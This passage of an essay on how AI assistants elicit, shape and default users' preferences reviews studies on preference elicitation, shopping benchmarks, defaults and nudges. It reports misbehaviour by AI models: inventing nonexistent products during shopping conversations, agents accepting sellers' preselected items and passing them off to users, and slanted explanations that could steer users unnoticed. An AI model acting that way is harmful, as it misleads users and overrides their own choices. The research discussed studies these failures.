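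A language model played the investors, each with fixed, hidden preferences. The test therefore shows that GUIDE is good at finding unstated preferences, but not what happens when a user has none. GUIDE's starting guesses come partly from a survey of real investors, which helps explain its early lead. If a user's answers carried little information, those guesses would largely determine the recommendation, and she would get whatever suits investors like her.

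*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." In a study with 30 people, CLIPR asked up to five questions about food and drink, then chose among responses to ambiguous kitchen requests. On familiar kinds of request, it picked the preferred response 84% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections. On unfamiliar kinds, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, a difference too small to be reliable.

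Almost all participants (96.7%) agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. People in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they hadn't made, so the CLIPR participants' agreement doesn't prove that the rules are right. Still, a user can read a list of rules and object to one, which is much harder with a probability distribution.

Hyk and Saisubramanian built the assumption that preferences stay stable into how CLIPR learns. CLIPR accepts a revised set of rules only if it does at least as well as the old set on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions. The same check could do harm when a user's preferences are still forming. If a man thought he liked cold drinks and then discovered hot tea, his earlier judgments would count against a new rule favoring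 hot tea.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that questions can produce preferences. Its program, DITTO, builds small custom tools on request, such as a study guide or an event planner, and places prompts inside them. A prompt might be a question, a rough sketch, or a set of alternative layouts. Twelve people used DITTO for three tasks each. In total, they saw 330 prompts and acted on 139. They later rated 169 preferences and said that 63% had emerged when they saw the prompt and had not already been on their minds.

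People may misjudge when a preference formed, so the 63% is only a rough figure. The experiment also had no comparison group using tools without prompts. But when participants acted on a prompt to express a preference, they picked one of DITTO's alternatives 79% of the time, so whoever writes the alternatives has a lot of influence over what people ask for.

Participants seldom faced the same design decision twice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether these new preferences would last. Only six pairs of choices were comparable, and people showed no sign of favouring the same layout again. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the next.

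### How many questions people will answer

Simulated users never get tired of questions, so a developer who tunes an assistant on them could easily conclude that it should ask more questions than real people will put up with. In simulated tests, Hyk and Saisubramanian gave GATE 15 rounds of questions to match CLIPR's budget, and found that it did worse with five. They asked their human participants no more than five.

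None of these experiments was designed to find how many questions people will answer before they give up. The best evidence on fatigue comes from DITTO, whose users could ignore any prompt. They acted on 24% of prompts the first time they saw them, but when a prompt they had ignored appeared again, they acted on it only 13% to 15% of the time. Fatigue may not be the main reason for the drop, because users had already shown no interest in those prompts.

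Users can welcome a question even when they ignore it. DITTO's users rated the prompts they ignored about as welcome as the ones they acted on, at 3.97 and 3.98 out of 5. Some said that seeing an alternative had confirmed that they liked what they already had. Users acted on half of the prompts that interrupted them, compared with 37% of the quieter ones, but some found the interruptions annoying. One participant told Kim and colleagues that the program needed "better questions, not more questions". Some people welcomed questions early in a planning task, when much was still undecided, and one objected to an important question because it came after he had made the decision.

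Tolerance for questions seems to depend more on the person than on the task. How welcome participants found the prompts varied much more from person to person than between learning, writing and planning tasks, although with 12 people the difference wasn't statistically significant. A participant's attitude to prompts in the first two sessions also predicted their attitude in the third. An assistant may therefore learn how much a user likes being questioned before it learns what the user wants. Three participants used DITTO for several more days, and all three wanted to keep a single profile of how it should question them, with adjustments for particular tasks.

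### Questions that change what people do

Questions can also affect what people do after the conversation ends. Asking people whether they intend to do something, or to predict whether they will, makes them slightly more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. This is separate from query theory's claim that the order of questions affects which reasons come to mind.

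Asking people whether they intend to do something, or predict that they will, can make them more likely to do it. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60%. The real effect may be smaller, since more carefully controlled studies tend to find less. Researchers also don't know why it happens. Some propose that the question brings an existing attitude to mind, others that people feel uncomfortable about failing to do what they predicted, but Wood and colleagues found little support for either explanation.

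The effect is large enough to worry people who run medical trials, where a questionnaire may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Because of this concern, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated an earlier review of randomised trials after several large preregistered studies had appeared. A shift this size would also have been easy to miss in the GATE experiments, which had 20 to 30 people per method.

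These studies asked people about their own future behaviour, so they have little bearing on a question about boot materials and are more relevant to the man with the job offer. Asking him whether he intends to take the job may make him slightly more likely to take it. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviour that people consider socially desirable, so "Do you plan to stay near your mother?" might influence him more than "Do you plan to turn the job down?", even though both questions are about the same decision.

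## Showing options and explaining features

A hiker who doesn't know what lugs do needs to see some boots or hear an explanation before she can answer a question about lug depth. Rewording the question won't help her. Saracay and colleagues built CoPref, a model of users like her that sets out what an assistant must do before a user can form a preference about each product feature. They used it to test five language models as shopping assistants.

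### How a user comes to have a preference

CoPref starts with the set F of all the features a user might care about, such as price, ankle height and lug depth. The user's preference state, S_t, is the set of features in F that she has a preference about at turn t, where a turn is one message from her and one reply from the assistant. Most earlier tests assume an expert user, for whom S_t equals F from the start. Such a user can answer any question about her preferences, so the best strategy is to ask her many questions. In CoPref, S_1 contains only a few features, and the assistant's messages add more.

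Whether a user needs examples or an explanation depends on the kind of feature. Saracay and colleagues borrow three kinds from information economics, which sorts product features by what a buyer needs to judge them. A user can state a preference about a search feature, such as size, as soon as someone asks. She has to see examples to judge an experience feature, as when she can't say whether she likes a high ankle until she sees one beside a low one. She needs an explanation to judge a credence feature, because she lacks the knowledge to make sense of the options.

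Let F_s, F_e and F_c be the search, experience and credence features. Let Q, E and X be the features that the assistant asks about, shows in examples and explains in its reply. The update is then:

S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ (Q ∩ F_s) ∪ (E ∩ (F_s ∪ F_e)) ∪ (X ∩ (F_s ∪ F_c))

A question therefore adds only search features. Examples add search and experience features, and explanations add search and credence features.

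Suppose the hiker begins with S_1 = {size, price, colour}, and the assistant's first reply deals with three other features:

| Feature | Kind, for this hiker | What the assistant does | Added to S_2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Search | Asks whether she avoids any materials | Yes |
| Ankle height | Experience | Shows a high boot beside a low one | Yes |
| Lug depth | Credence | Asks how many millimetres she wants | No |

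Now S_2 = {size, price, colour, material, ankle height}. Lug depth stays out until the assistant explains what difference it makes.

Material and ankle height enter S_2 in the same way, although the hiker had avoided leather all along and had no view on ankle height until she saw the boots. CoPref's preference state doesn't distinguish a preference she has just formed from one she has just remembered to mention.

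### Testing the idea on people

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and could then state a preference.

Every participant asked for help at least once, although 28% said they were very familiar with sweaters. About 44% asked for examples of one feature and an explanation of another, and the rest asked for only one kind of help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

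These two percentages probably overstate how often people formed a real preference, because Saracay and colleagues counted any typed answer as a preference, even if the participant had improvised it. They also had no comparison group that got a second chance to answer without help, and they didn't ask participants again later. The better-supported finding is that people will admit to being unsure when a form makes it easy. An assistant could make it easy by adding "or shall I show you some?" to its questions.

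Participants also needed help with different things. Gender was the only feature that they all put in the same category, though requests for explanations clustered on a few features, such as shoulder style. An assistant therefore can't rely on a fixed list of features to explain.

### The CoShop benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which assistants serve simulated CoPref users. It has 100 users for each of its clothes, film and book catalogues. Each user's target item comes from the records of a real person who bought, read or highly rated it. The average clothes shopper starts with preferences on about four of the 37 features that apply to her target. A language model writes her messages but sees only the features in her current preference state, so it can't reveal preferences she hasn't formed.

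Each test has four stages:

1. **Conversation.** The assistant talks to the user for up to five turns. It can ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items.
2. **Research.** It searches the catalogue more thoroughly, retrieving up to 250 items.
3. **Report.** It describes five recommendations.
4. **Selection.** The user picks one of the five, judging only by the features in her final preference state.

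Team accuracy is the share of users who pick their target. An assistant can fail by leaving the target out of its report, or by including it when the user hasn't learned enough to recognise it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% across the three catalogues when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% with CoPref users. Unformed preferences explain only part of that drop. In an intermediate test, where users began with few preferences but could answer a question about any feature, the model averaged about 51%. Its score fell roughly another 24 points when some features required examples or explanations.

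No model scored above 56% in any catalogue. GPT-5.2 scored 56% with clothes, where its reports included the target for 65% of shoppers, so 9% of shoppers were shown the target but chose something else. When Saracay and colleagues gave users complete descriptions and all their preferences at the selection stage, users picked the target more often than the models had ranked it first, which means well-informed users judged the final five items better than the assistant did.

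GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, beat GPT-5.2 by 46% to 21% on films and by 20% to 6% on books. It typically used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two. Saracay and colleagues suspect that the larger models were too strongly biased toward saving the user's time. Developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, so there is more to learn from their mistakes than from their scores.

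None of the models explained a technical feature without being asked, even though their instructions described all three kinds of feature and told them to explain unfamiliar ones. In two published transcripts, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did explain fabrics, but only because the simulated shopper asked. A real hiker who hears "lug depth" might also ask what it means, or she might pick a number without knowing.

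GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what users had already told it. One shopper asked for a plain black crew-neck T-shirt in a men's medium, under $30, with no hood, pockets or lining. A turn later, the model asked whether he still wanted a crew neck, then asked separately about the pocket, hood, lining, size and price.

The two transcripts with the fabric explanations involve the same shopper, whose target was a black cotton dress with a frilled collar. She told both models that she had no budget in mind, because price was an experience feature for her and she hadn't seen any dresses yet. GPT-5.2 used up its 20 questions before showing her six dresses with detailed descriptions, from which she learned that she wanted a collar, no stretch, and a price under $40. It found the target on the last turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never showed her a dress. It recorded that she had no strong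 preference about budget, length or sleeves, and failed to find the target.

Most models showed items during the conversation, but their descriptions tended to repeat features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these with descriptions that listed every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, and the share of preferences its users developed rose from 44% to 61%. By contrast, giving two models access to users' past purchases or ratings lowered their team accuracy in all three catalogues. GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 46% to 24% with films and from 42% to 34% with clothes.

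Fuller descriptions might help real people less than they help simulated users. A simulated user can process the seventieth feature in a list as easily as the first, but a real shopper would skim, and too much choice can make deciding harder.

### What CoShop leaves out

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that CoPref simplifies its users in two ways. One suitable example or explanation is always enough for a user to form a preference, and she never changes her mind afterwards. Both simplifications make her easier to help than a real person, who might look at several boots before realising that she needs someone to explain the soles.

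CoShop's method of sorting features is also questionable because it relies on what people bought rather than what they knew. If a shopper bought black clothes more than twice as often as their share of the catalogue would predict, colour counts as a search feature for her when her target is black. If she bought them at about the expected rate, it is an experience feature, and if she bought them less than half as often or never, it is a credence feature. This rule makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers in the book test, although a reader may want a book by a new author without needing a technical explanation. The program that identified which features a question referred to was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions went unrewarded.

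The most serious limitation is that every user has a fixed target from the start. When the assistant mentions a feature in the right way, the user comes to prefer whatever her target has. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained four kinds of fabric to the dress shopper and recommended cotton or a stretch fabric such as jersey. She then said she wanted cotton, because her target was cotton. If her target had been chiffon, the same explanation would have led her to want chiffon.

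CoShop's simulated users have preferences written in advance, so a slanted explanation scores as well as a fair one. If an assistant said that serious walkers always choose deep lugs, a simulated hiker whose target had shallow lugs would still choose shallow ones, but a real hiker might buy the deep ones. CoShop measures how well an assistant helps users discover their preset preferences, but it can't detect an assistant that steers them.

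### Seeing several options before reacting

An assistant can show examples one at a time, adjusting each to the user's last comment, or show several before asking for a reaction. Research on design suggests that showing several together is often better.

In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) had 33 people design a web advertisement for a magazine. Each person made five trial versions and a final one, with equal time and the same amount of feedback. The serial group received feedback after each trial version. The parallel group made three versions before receiving feedback on them, then two more before receiving feedback again.

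The parallel group's final advertisements received 445 clicks per million views online, compared with 398 for the serial group's. Experts who didn't know which group had made each advertisement also rated the parallel group's higher, at 24.4 out of 50 against 21.7. The parallel group's versions were more varied, and one serial participant reported having "pretty much stuck with the same idea". Eight of the 17 people in the serial group described the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did.

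Variety alone doesn't explain the result, because people whose versions differed more did not get more clicks or higher ratings. Dow and colleagues suggest that people learned more by comparing feedback on several versions side by side, though they did not test this separately. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, which reports a later experiment with engineering tasks, also found that working in parallel led to more successful designs and wider exploration. Participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so users may not think to ask an assistant for several options.

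This evidence is indirect, since the participants made the designs themselves and were trying to please other people. A 2006 study by Tohidi and colleagues, which Dow and colleagues cite, is closer to an assistant's situation. People who saw a single prototype held back harsh criticism for fear of offending its designer, and those who saw several criticised more freely. Users may worry less about offending a program. Even so, seeing three drafts lets them say which is closest instead of having to decide whether a single draft is good enough.

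Showing an example first can also narrow the ideas people consider, an effect design researchers call fixation. In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked student designers for ideas for things like a bicycle rack for a car and a spill-proof coffee cup. Students who also saw a picture of an existing solution tended to copy its features, including ones that broke the rules of the task, even when told to avoid them.

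Early attempts to repeat this result largely failed, and later research is mixed. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas resembling them and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were also more novel. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar experiments, found that methods and results varied widely. An assistant's first draft may therefore limit what a writer goes on to ask for, but it can also lead her to ideas she would not have had alone.

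### Showing writers what could change

A draft shows a writer one combination of tone, length and detail, and she may not notice that any of them could be different. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, tried to make those possibilities visible. Their program shows a draft beside one to three sliders with labels such as "Formality" or "Vividness", and chooses the sliders afresh for each request:

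1. A language model writes 30 different responses to the request.
2. The program records the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each response.
3. It finds up to three directions in which those numbers vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
4. A second language model compares responses from opposite ends of each direction and gives it a name.

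When the writer moves a slider, the program changes the model's internal activity as it writes a new draft:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ Σ α_k v_k

Here h is the model's internal activity at one point in the text, ‖h‖ is its size, v_k is the direction for slider k, and α_k is the slider's position, from −1.5 to 1.5. A slider at zero has no effect. Each slider comes with sample text from both ends of its range, and the writer can highlight what changed between drafts.

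Sixteen people revised drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions to the same model. All 16 agreed that the sliders offered changes they had wanted to make. Fifteen said they would not have thought to request the same changes in writing, and one was neutral. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 minutes with typed instructions, and people felt about equally successful with both.

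Before seeing the sliders, participants wrote down what they meant to change. Some sliders were only better names for what people already wanted. For example, someone who wanted "more seriousness" chose Formality. Other sliders seem to have helped people clarify a vaguer idea. A participant who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable picked a slider called Dissonance and explained, "I couldn't think of how to describe it."

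Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders during that part of the experiment. This instruction may have made participants more inclined to say they wanted what the sliders offered. Participants also valued being able to say exactly what they meant. When asked which version they would use for their own writing, eight chose the sliders and eight chose typed instructions.

A slider leaves the writer free to go in either direction, so it influences her less than a single rewritten draft would. But the program can only offer differences that appear among the model's own 30 responses. If all 30 describe the storm from a distance, there will be no slider for describing it through the eyes of someone caught in it. The writer may never think of that possibility, and she can't tell from the sliders that it is missing.

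### Choosing what to show

The hiker's assistant should keep to what she has already settled and vary what she hasn't considered. Three black boots in her size for under $150 will teach her very little if their descriptions only repeat the size, colour and price. The assistant could choose these three instead:

| Boot | Ankle | Lugs | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Shallow | Light and comfortable on dry paths, but slips in mud |
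| B | High | Shallow | Holds the ankle more firmly, but also slips in mud |
| C | High | Deep | Holds the ankle firmly and grips mud, but feels stiff on pavement |

Boots A and B differ mainly in the ankle, and boots B and C mainly in the lugs. If the hiker prefers C to B, the lugs are probably the reason. If the assistant had shown her only A and C, her choice could have reflected either feature. Real boots seldom differ this neatly, so the assistant should also ask what she liked about the one she chose.

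Each description gives an advantage and a drawback, because the user will probably judge lug depth by the first explanation she hears. Praising only boot C would already be recommending it, and people tend to favour a recommended option partly because it was recommended.

The boots an assistant shows also have to exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented items in 47% of its CoShop conversations, and the open model gpt-oss-120b did so in 31%. If the assistant invents a light, waterproof, deep-lugged boot for $90 and the hiker decides she loves it, she has a preference that no shop can satisfy.

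Although the man with the job offer has no real examples of his future to look through, an assistant can describe an ordinary week in each city, using facts it can check, such as the rent, the commute and the trains to his mother's town. It can't check whether he would make friends in either city, so it shouldn't write a scene in which he does. One vivid week could also determine how he imagines the whole move. Describing a good week and a bad week in each city would give him more to compare, though none of these experiments tested examples on a decision like his.

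## Setting a default

An assistant that fills in a boot order form for the hiker has to enter a width, even if it hasn't asked her about width or explained it. If it enters "medium" and she does nothing, she gets medium-width boots. She can still choose any other width with one click. But people are far more likely to keep a default than to pick the same option unprompted, and an assistant sets many defaults that its users never see.

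### Pensions and organ donation

In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had started enrolling new employees in its 401(k) retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Previously, new employees had to sign up. Of the people hired in the year after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to join.

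The default also influenced how much people saved. The company set contributions at 3% of pay and put the money in a low-risk fund, a combination that few employees had picked for themselves. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that about three-quarters of participants under automatic enrolment at first keep both the default rate and the default investments. Some of them would probably have saved more if they had signed up on their own.

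In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries' rules on organ donation. In Austria, where people were donors unless they objected, 99.98% counted as consenting, while in Germany, where people had to sign up, 12% did. Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be donors. 42% agreed when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The default of not donating therefore changed the result much more than the default of donating did.

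The country figures measure consent rather than transplants, and an Austrian who has never thought about donation counts as consenting. Whether a transplant follows depends on how people die, whether hospitals identify possible donors, and often whether the family agrees. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raises actual donations by about 16%, far less than the gap in consent. Their estimate also relies on comparing countries that differ in other ways.

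### Why people keep defaults

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) discuss three explanations for the effect of defaults. The first is ease, since keeping a default takes no effort. The second is endorsement, which means that people take the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is endowment, which means that people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. Query theory is one explanation for this. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when endorsement or endowment was involved.

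The company Madrian and Shea studied provides good evidence that people treat a default as an endorsement. After it began enrolling new staff automatically, employees the change didn't affect moved their own savings towards the default fund. They had no default themselves, so the ease of keeping one can't explain the shift. They did not copy the default contribution rate, perhaps because they knew more about what they could afford to save than about investment funds.

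Endorsement probably matters most for the hiker too. She assumes the assistant knows more about boots than she does, so she may read "medium" as its judgment about her feet. Making the box easier to change won't help much if she thinks the entry is advice.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with about 74,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies where people either took an option or didn't, making it the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points. Results varied a lot. Forty-six comparisons showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones.

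A default is a kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing options or greatly changing their cost. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges of all kinds and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. They also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't.

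In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data and judged the bias severe. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The paper's title fits nudges that only provide information, for which the corrected average was zero and the evidence against an effect was strong. It fits less well for nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. Their corrected average was 0.12, and the evidence was about evenly balanced between some effect and none. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, that average rose to 0.23.

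Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the correction's assumption that true effects are spread evenly on either side of the average. Under that assumption, an average near zero means that almost half of all nudges backfire. Since 91% of the estimates are positive, the correction implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. A method without this assumption puts the average of the positive effects at 0.37. That figure excludes negative effects by design, so it can't be used to estimate how often nudges backfire.

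The average effect may be meaningless. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the interventions are too different to average, with or without the correction. According to Replication Index, the largest effect in the collection came from a cafeteria study in which people ate more when they were served bigger portions.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids publication bias by using the full records of two American nudge units, which test nudges for public agencies. Across 126 trials, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. This gap is a good reason to distrust published averages for nudges in general. But it is only weak evidence about defaults, because the units mostly tested letters, emails and reminders and hardly ever changed a default.

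### When a default beats making people choose

An employer can require an active choice instead of setting a default, as one large American financial company did until late 1997. New employees there had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and about 95% returned it. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, which left people out unless they called. Carroll and colleagues found that 69% of employees hired under the old system had joined by their third month, compared with 41% under the new one. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but most of those changes made joining more attractive.

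Carroll and colleagues then built a model of when each arrangement is better. An employee has an ideal savings rate, s, and the employer sets a default, d. For each period she stays at the default, she loses

L = κ(s − d)²

where κ sets how much a mismatch costs. Switching to her ideal rate costs her time and trouble, c, which varies from one period to the next because some weeks are busier than others. She switches when c falls below a cutoff, c*. Her tendency to procrastinate is captured by β, the weight she gives to future costs compared with today's. Someone with β = 1 treats them alike, and someone with β = ½ counts future costs at half their value. The cutoff is the cost at which switching today seems no better or worse than waiting:

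c* = β(L + φ)

Here φ is her expected total loss, which rearranges to

φ = E(c | c < c*) + L × P(c > c*) / P(c < c*)

The first part is her average cost when she switches, and the second is what she loses while she waits. Under an active choice, everyone switches at once, at an average cost of E(c), so a default is better when the average φ across employees is below E(c).

Suppose the cost of switching is equally likely to be any amount from $20 to $100, so an active choice costs $60 on average. Let κ be $2.50 per squared percentage point.

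| Gap between default and ideal rate | Loss per period | Total loss, β = 1 | Total loss, β = ½ | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | $0 | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| 1 point | $2.50 | $38 | $51 | $60 |
| 2 points | $10 | $50 | $65 | $60 |
| 4 points | $40 | $60 | $80 | $60 |
| 8 points | $160 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

A procrastinator whose default is four points off switches only when switching costs $60 or less, which gives her an even chance of switching in each period. She pays $40 on average when she switches and expects to lose another $40 while waiting. If the default is eight points off, the mismatch is so costly that even she switches immediately. The worst defaults for procrastinators are therefore moderately wrong ones, because the losses are substantial but never seem urgent enough to make them switch right away.

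Suppose an employer whose workers procrastinate sets the default at 6%. If half of them want 5% and half want 7%, the default costs each of them $51 and is better than requiring an active choice. If equal numbers want 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%, it costs them $72 on average, and the employer would do better to make them choose. If those same people didn't procrastinate, the default would cost $55 and would again be better than making them choose.

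Carroll and colleagues prove which policy is best when people's ideal savings rates are spread evenly over a range. If people want similar rates, a default in the middle is best. If they want different rates and procrastinate a lot, it is best to require them to choose. If they want different rates but procrastinate only a little, the best default is towards one end of the range, so that people who want a rate far from it switch at once and the others can wait until switching is convenient.

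The model assumes that employees have settled preferences they just haven't acted on, meaning that each knows her ideal rate and the default doesn't change it. That assumption seems reasonable for savings rates, since employees who had to choose immediately picked rates similar to those other employees reached after 30 months. Carroll and colleagues accept that it fails for investments, where employees know less than the planner and treat the default as advice, and they recommend a well-chosen default there.

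As with investments, the hiker has no ideal lug depth to measure a default against, so the assistant can reasonably pick a boot that suits the paths she has described. The man with the job offer has no settled preference either, but the assistant doesn't know better than he does whether he should accept. If it schedules a refusal for Friday and he is still undecided then, the refusal will be sent and he won't be able to reverse it on Saturday.

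### Assumptions that users never see

Anything an assistant assumes without asking is a default, because it stands unless the user changes it. Suppose a man who is considering moving to a new city asks for an itinerary for his second weekend there. The assistant plans museums and restaurants in the centre, although he could just as well spend the time in the suburbs where he would live. He comes home with a view of the city that depends on a choice he didn't know the assistant had made.

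These choices are even harder to notice in code. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program to merge two customer lists, and the program keeps the older address whenever the lists disagree. If she can't read code, she will find out only when parcels go to the wrong address.

Employees can at least see from a pension form that they have something to decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that real employees may go a long time without thinking about their pensions, whereas those in the model weigh the cost of switching in every period. A user who doesn't know that the assistant has made an assumption can't weigh whether to change it, even though that might take only one short message.

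An assistant can't mention every assumption it makes, since a hundred lines of code may contain dozens. Under the model, it can leave an assumption unmentioned if nearly everyone would want the same thing, such as correct spelling in a letter, because a silent default then does little harm. If users want different things and a wrong guess would be hard to undo, the assistant should mention the assumption where the user will see it before acting on the work.

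### Announced and personalised defaults

Announcing a default doesn't seem to weaken it much. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people complete hypothetical end-of-life care instructions with one option already selected. Participants still tended to keep the default when the researchers told them about it and its likely influence. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, reports that disclosing nudges in general doesn't change how susceptible people are to them, but that whether people already wanted the option does.

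Existing preferences offer some protection against a default, so users who haven't formed any are more easily swayed by one. Announcing the default can strengthen the implied endorsement. If an assistant tells a hiker, "I've assumed medium width, which suits most people," it discloses its choice but also gives her a reason to accept it.

Announcing a default is still worthwhile because it brings out unstated preferences. If the assistant says it has assumed leather boots, a hiker who avoids leather has a chance to object. But if she accepts an announced medium width, that still isn't evidence that she wanted one.

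Asking people to think about their preferences before they accept a default may reduce its influence more than telling them about it. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosing a default left its effect largely intact, while having people spell out their preferences weakened it. An assistant could ask the hiker whether her shoes ever feel tight before it shows her the completed form. She can answer that from experience, unlike a question about lug depth.

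A personalised default uses what the assistant knows about the user to make a better guess. Employers rarely personalise default savings rates, partly because they worry about the legal consequences of treating employees differently. Assistants don't face quite the same obstacle, and they often know more about each user. In the example above, a guess that is one point off instead of four reduces a procrastinator's loss from $80 to $51. Carroll and colleagues note that their results still apply if the planner's guess is imperfect. The results then depend on how much people given the same guess still differ from one another.

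Personal data doesn't always improve the guess. In CoShop, two models got worse at helping shoppers when given past purchases or ratings. The hiker's past purchases might all be trainers, which show her size but not what she needs on a wet hill.

A personalised default can also seem to confirm itself. If the assistant fills in medium width because the hiker kept it last time, and she kept it last time because the assistant had filled it in, its records will show a consistent preference that she may never have had. To avoid this, the assistant should record which settings she chose herself and which she left at the default.

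### Defaults that reach the user through an agent

An agent is an assistant that acts for the user, for example by placing an order on a website. It tends to accept the defaults that other people have set.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, built on six models, buy groceries from a simulated online shop. The agents chose one of two products in each of six categories. Some versions of the shop preselected one product in each pair. The researchers varied which one, so an agent that ignored the preselection would end up with that product half the time. Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 86% of the time when set to reason at length.

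Models varied widely around the average. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from keeping the selected product 84% of the time to 48%, about the rate expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it every time in at least one setting. More reasoning didn't protect agents from every kind of influence. When the shop labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

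The prompt didn't tell these agents what the user liked. It mentioned a meal with friends and told them to select their preferred products. The experiment therefore closely matches the case of a user who hasn't formed a preference, but it doesn't show that an agent would keep a default that conflicted with the user's request.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested agents on a task with better and worse answers. In this game, players choose a basket of prizes and pay to see what each basket contains. In some rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes in total as a default. This was usually a good choice, and it raised GPT-4o Mini's average score from 143 points to 180. Four models had exactly the same average with the default, which suggests they accepted it almost every time. The 2026 version of this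 research, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, reports that models respond to nudges far more than people do, whether the nudges improve or worsen their results. Some newer reasoning models came closer to human levels, but not consistently.

The wording around a default can matter more than which model is used. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models decide how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a pool shared with three other players. The prompt included a number already filled in, such as 26, which no sensible strategy recommends. GPT-5.4 gave that number a 27% probability when the prompt said it was pre-selected and could be changed, and 88% when the prompt said it had been pre-filled and the model could keep it or choose another. On average, defaults influenced models least when the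 prompt told them to select whatever number they preferred. The GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, so these figures may overstate the effect on agents that reason first.

Companies have an incentive to exploit this. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudging" for changes in how options are presented that influence AI agents without making the choice much worse for people. They developed a way to measure mecha-nudging and applied it to more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy.

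Suppose the hiker asks an agent to order her boots, and the shop has already added a $15 bottle of waterproofing spray to the basket. The agent leaves it there and reports that it has ordered boots and spray. If she had ordered the boots herself, she might have recognised the spray as a sales trick. But because her assistant ordered it, the shop's default looks like a knowledgeable helper's judgment of what she needs.

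Halimeh and colleagues suggest that agents check important actions against the user's criteria before carrying them out. This would catch leather boots if the hiker had ruled out leather, but not the spray, because she never mentioned it. For choices the user hasn't considered, the agent needs to keep track of what the website had already selected and tell her before it pays.

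## Recommending an option

If the assistant recommends a boot instead of choosing one by default, the hiker has to agree to it. But she can judge the recommendation only by what she knows, and much of what she knows about lugs comes from the same assistant.

### Predicted ratings and the questions a shop asks

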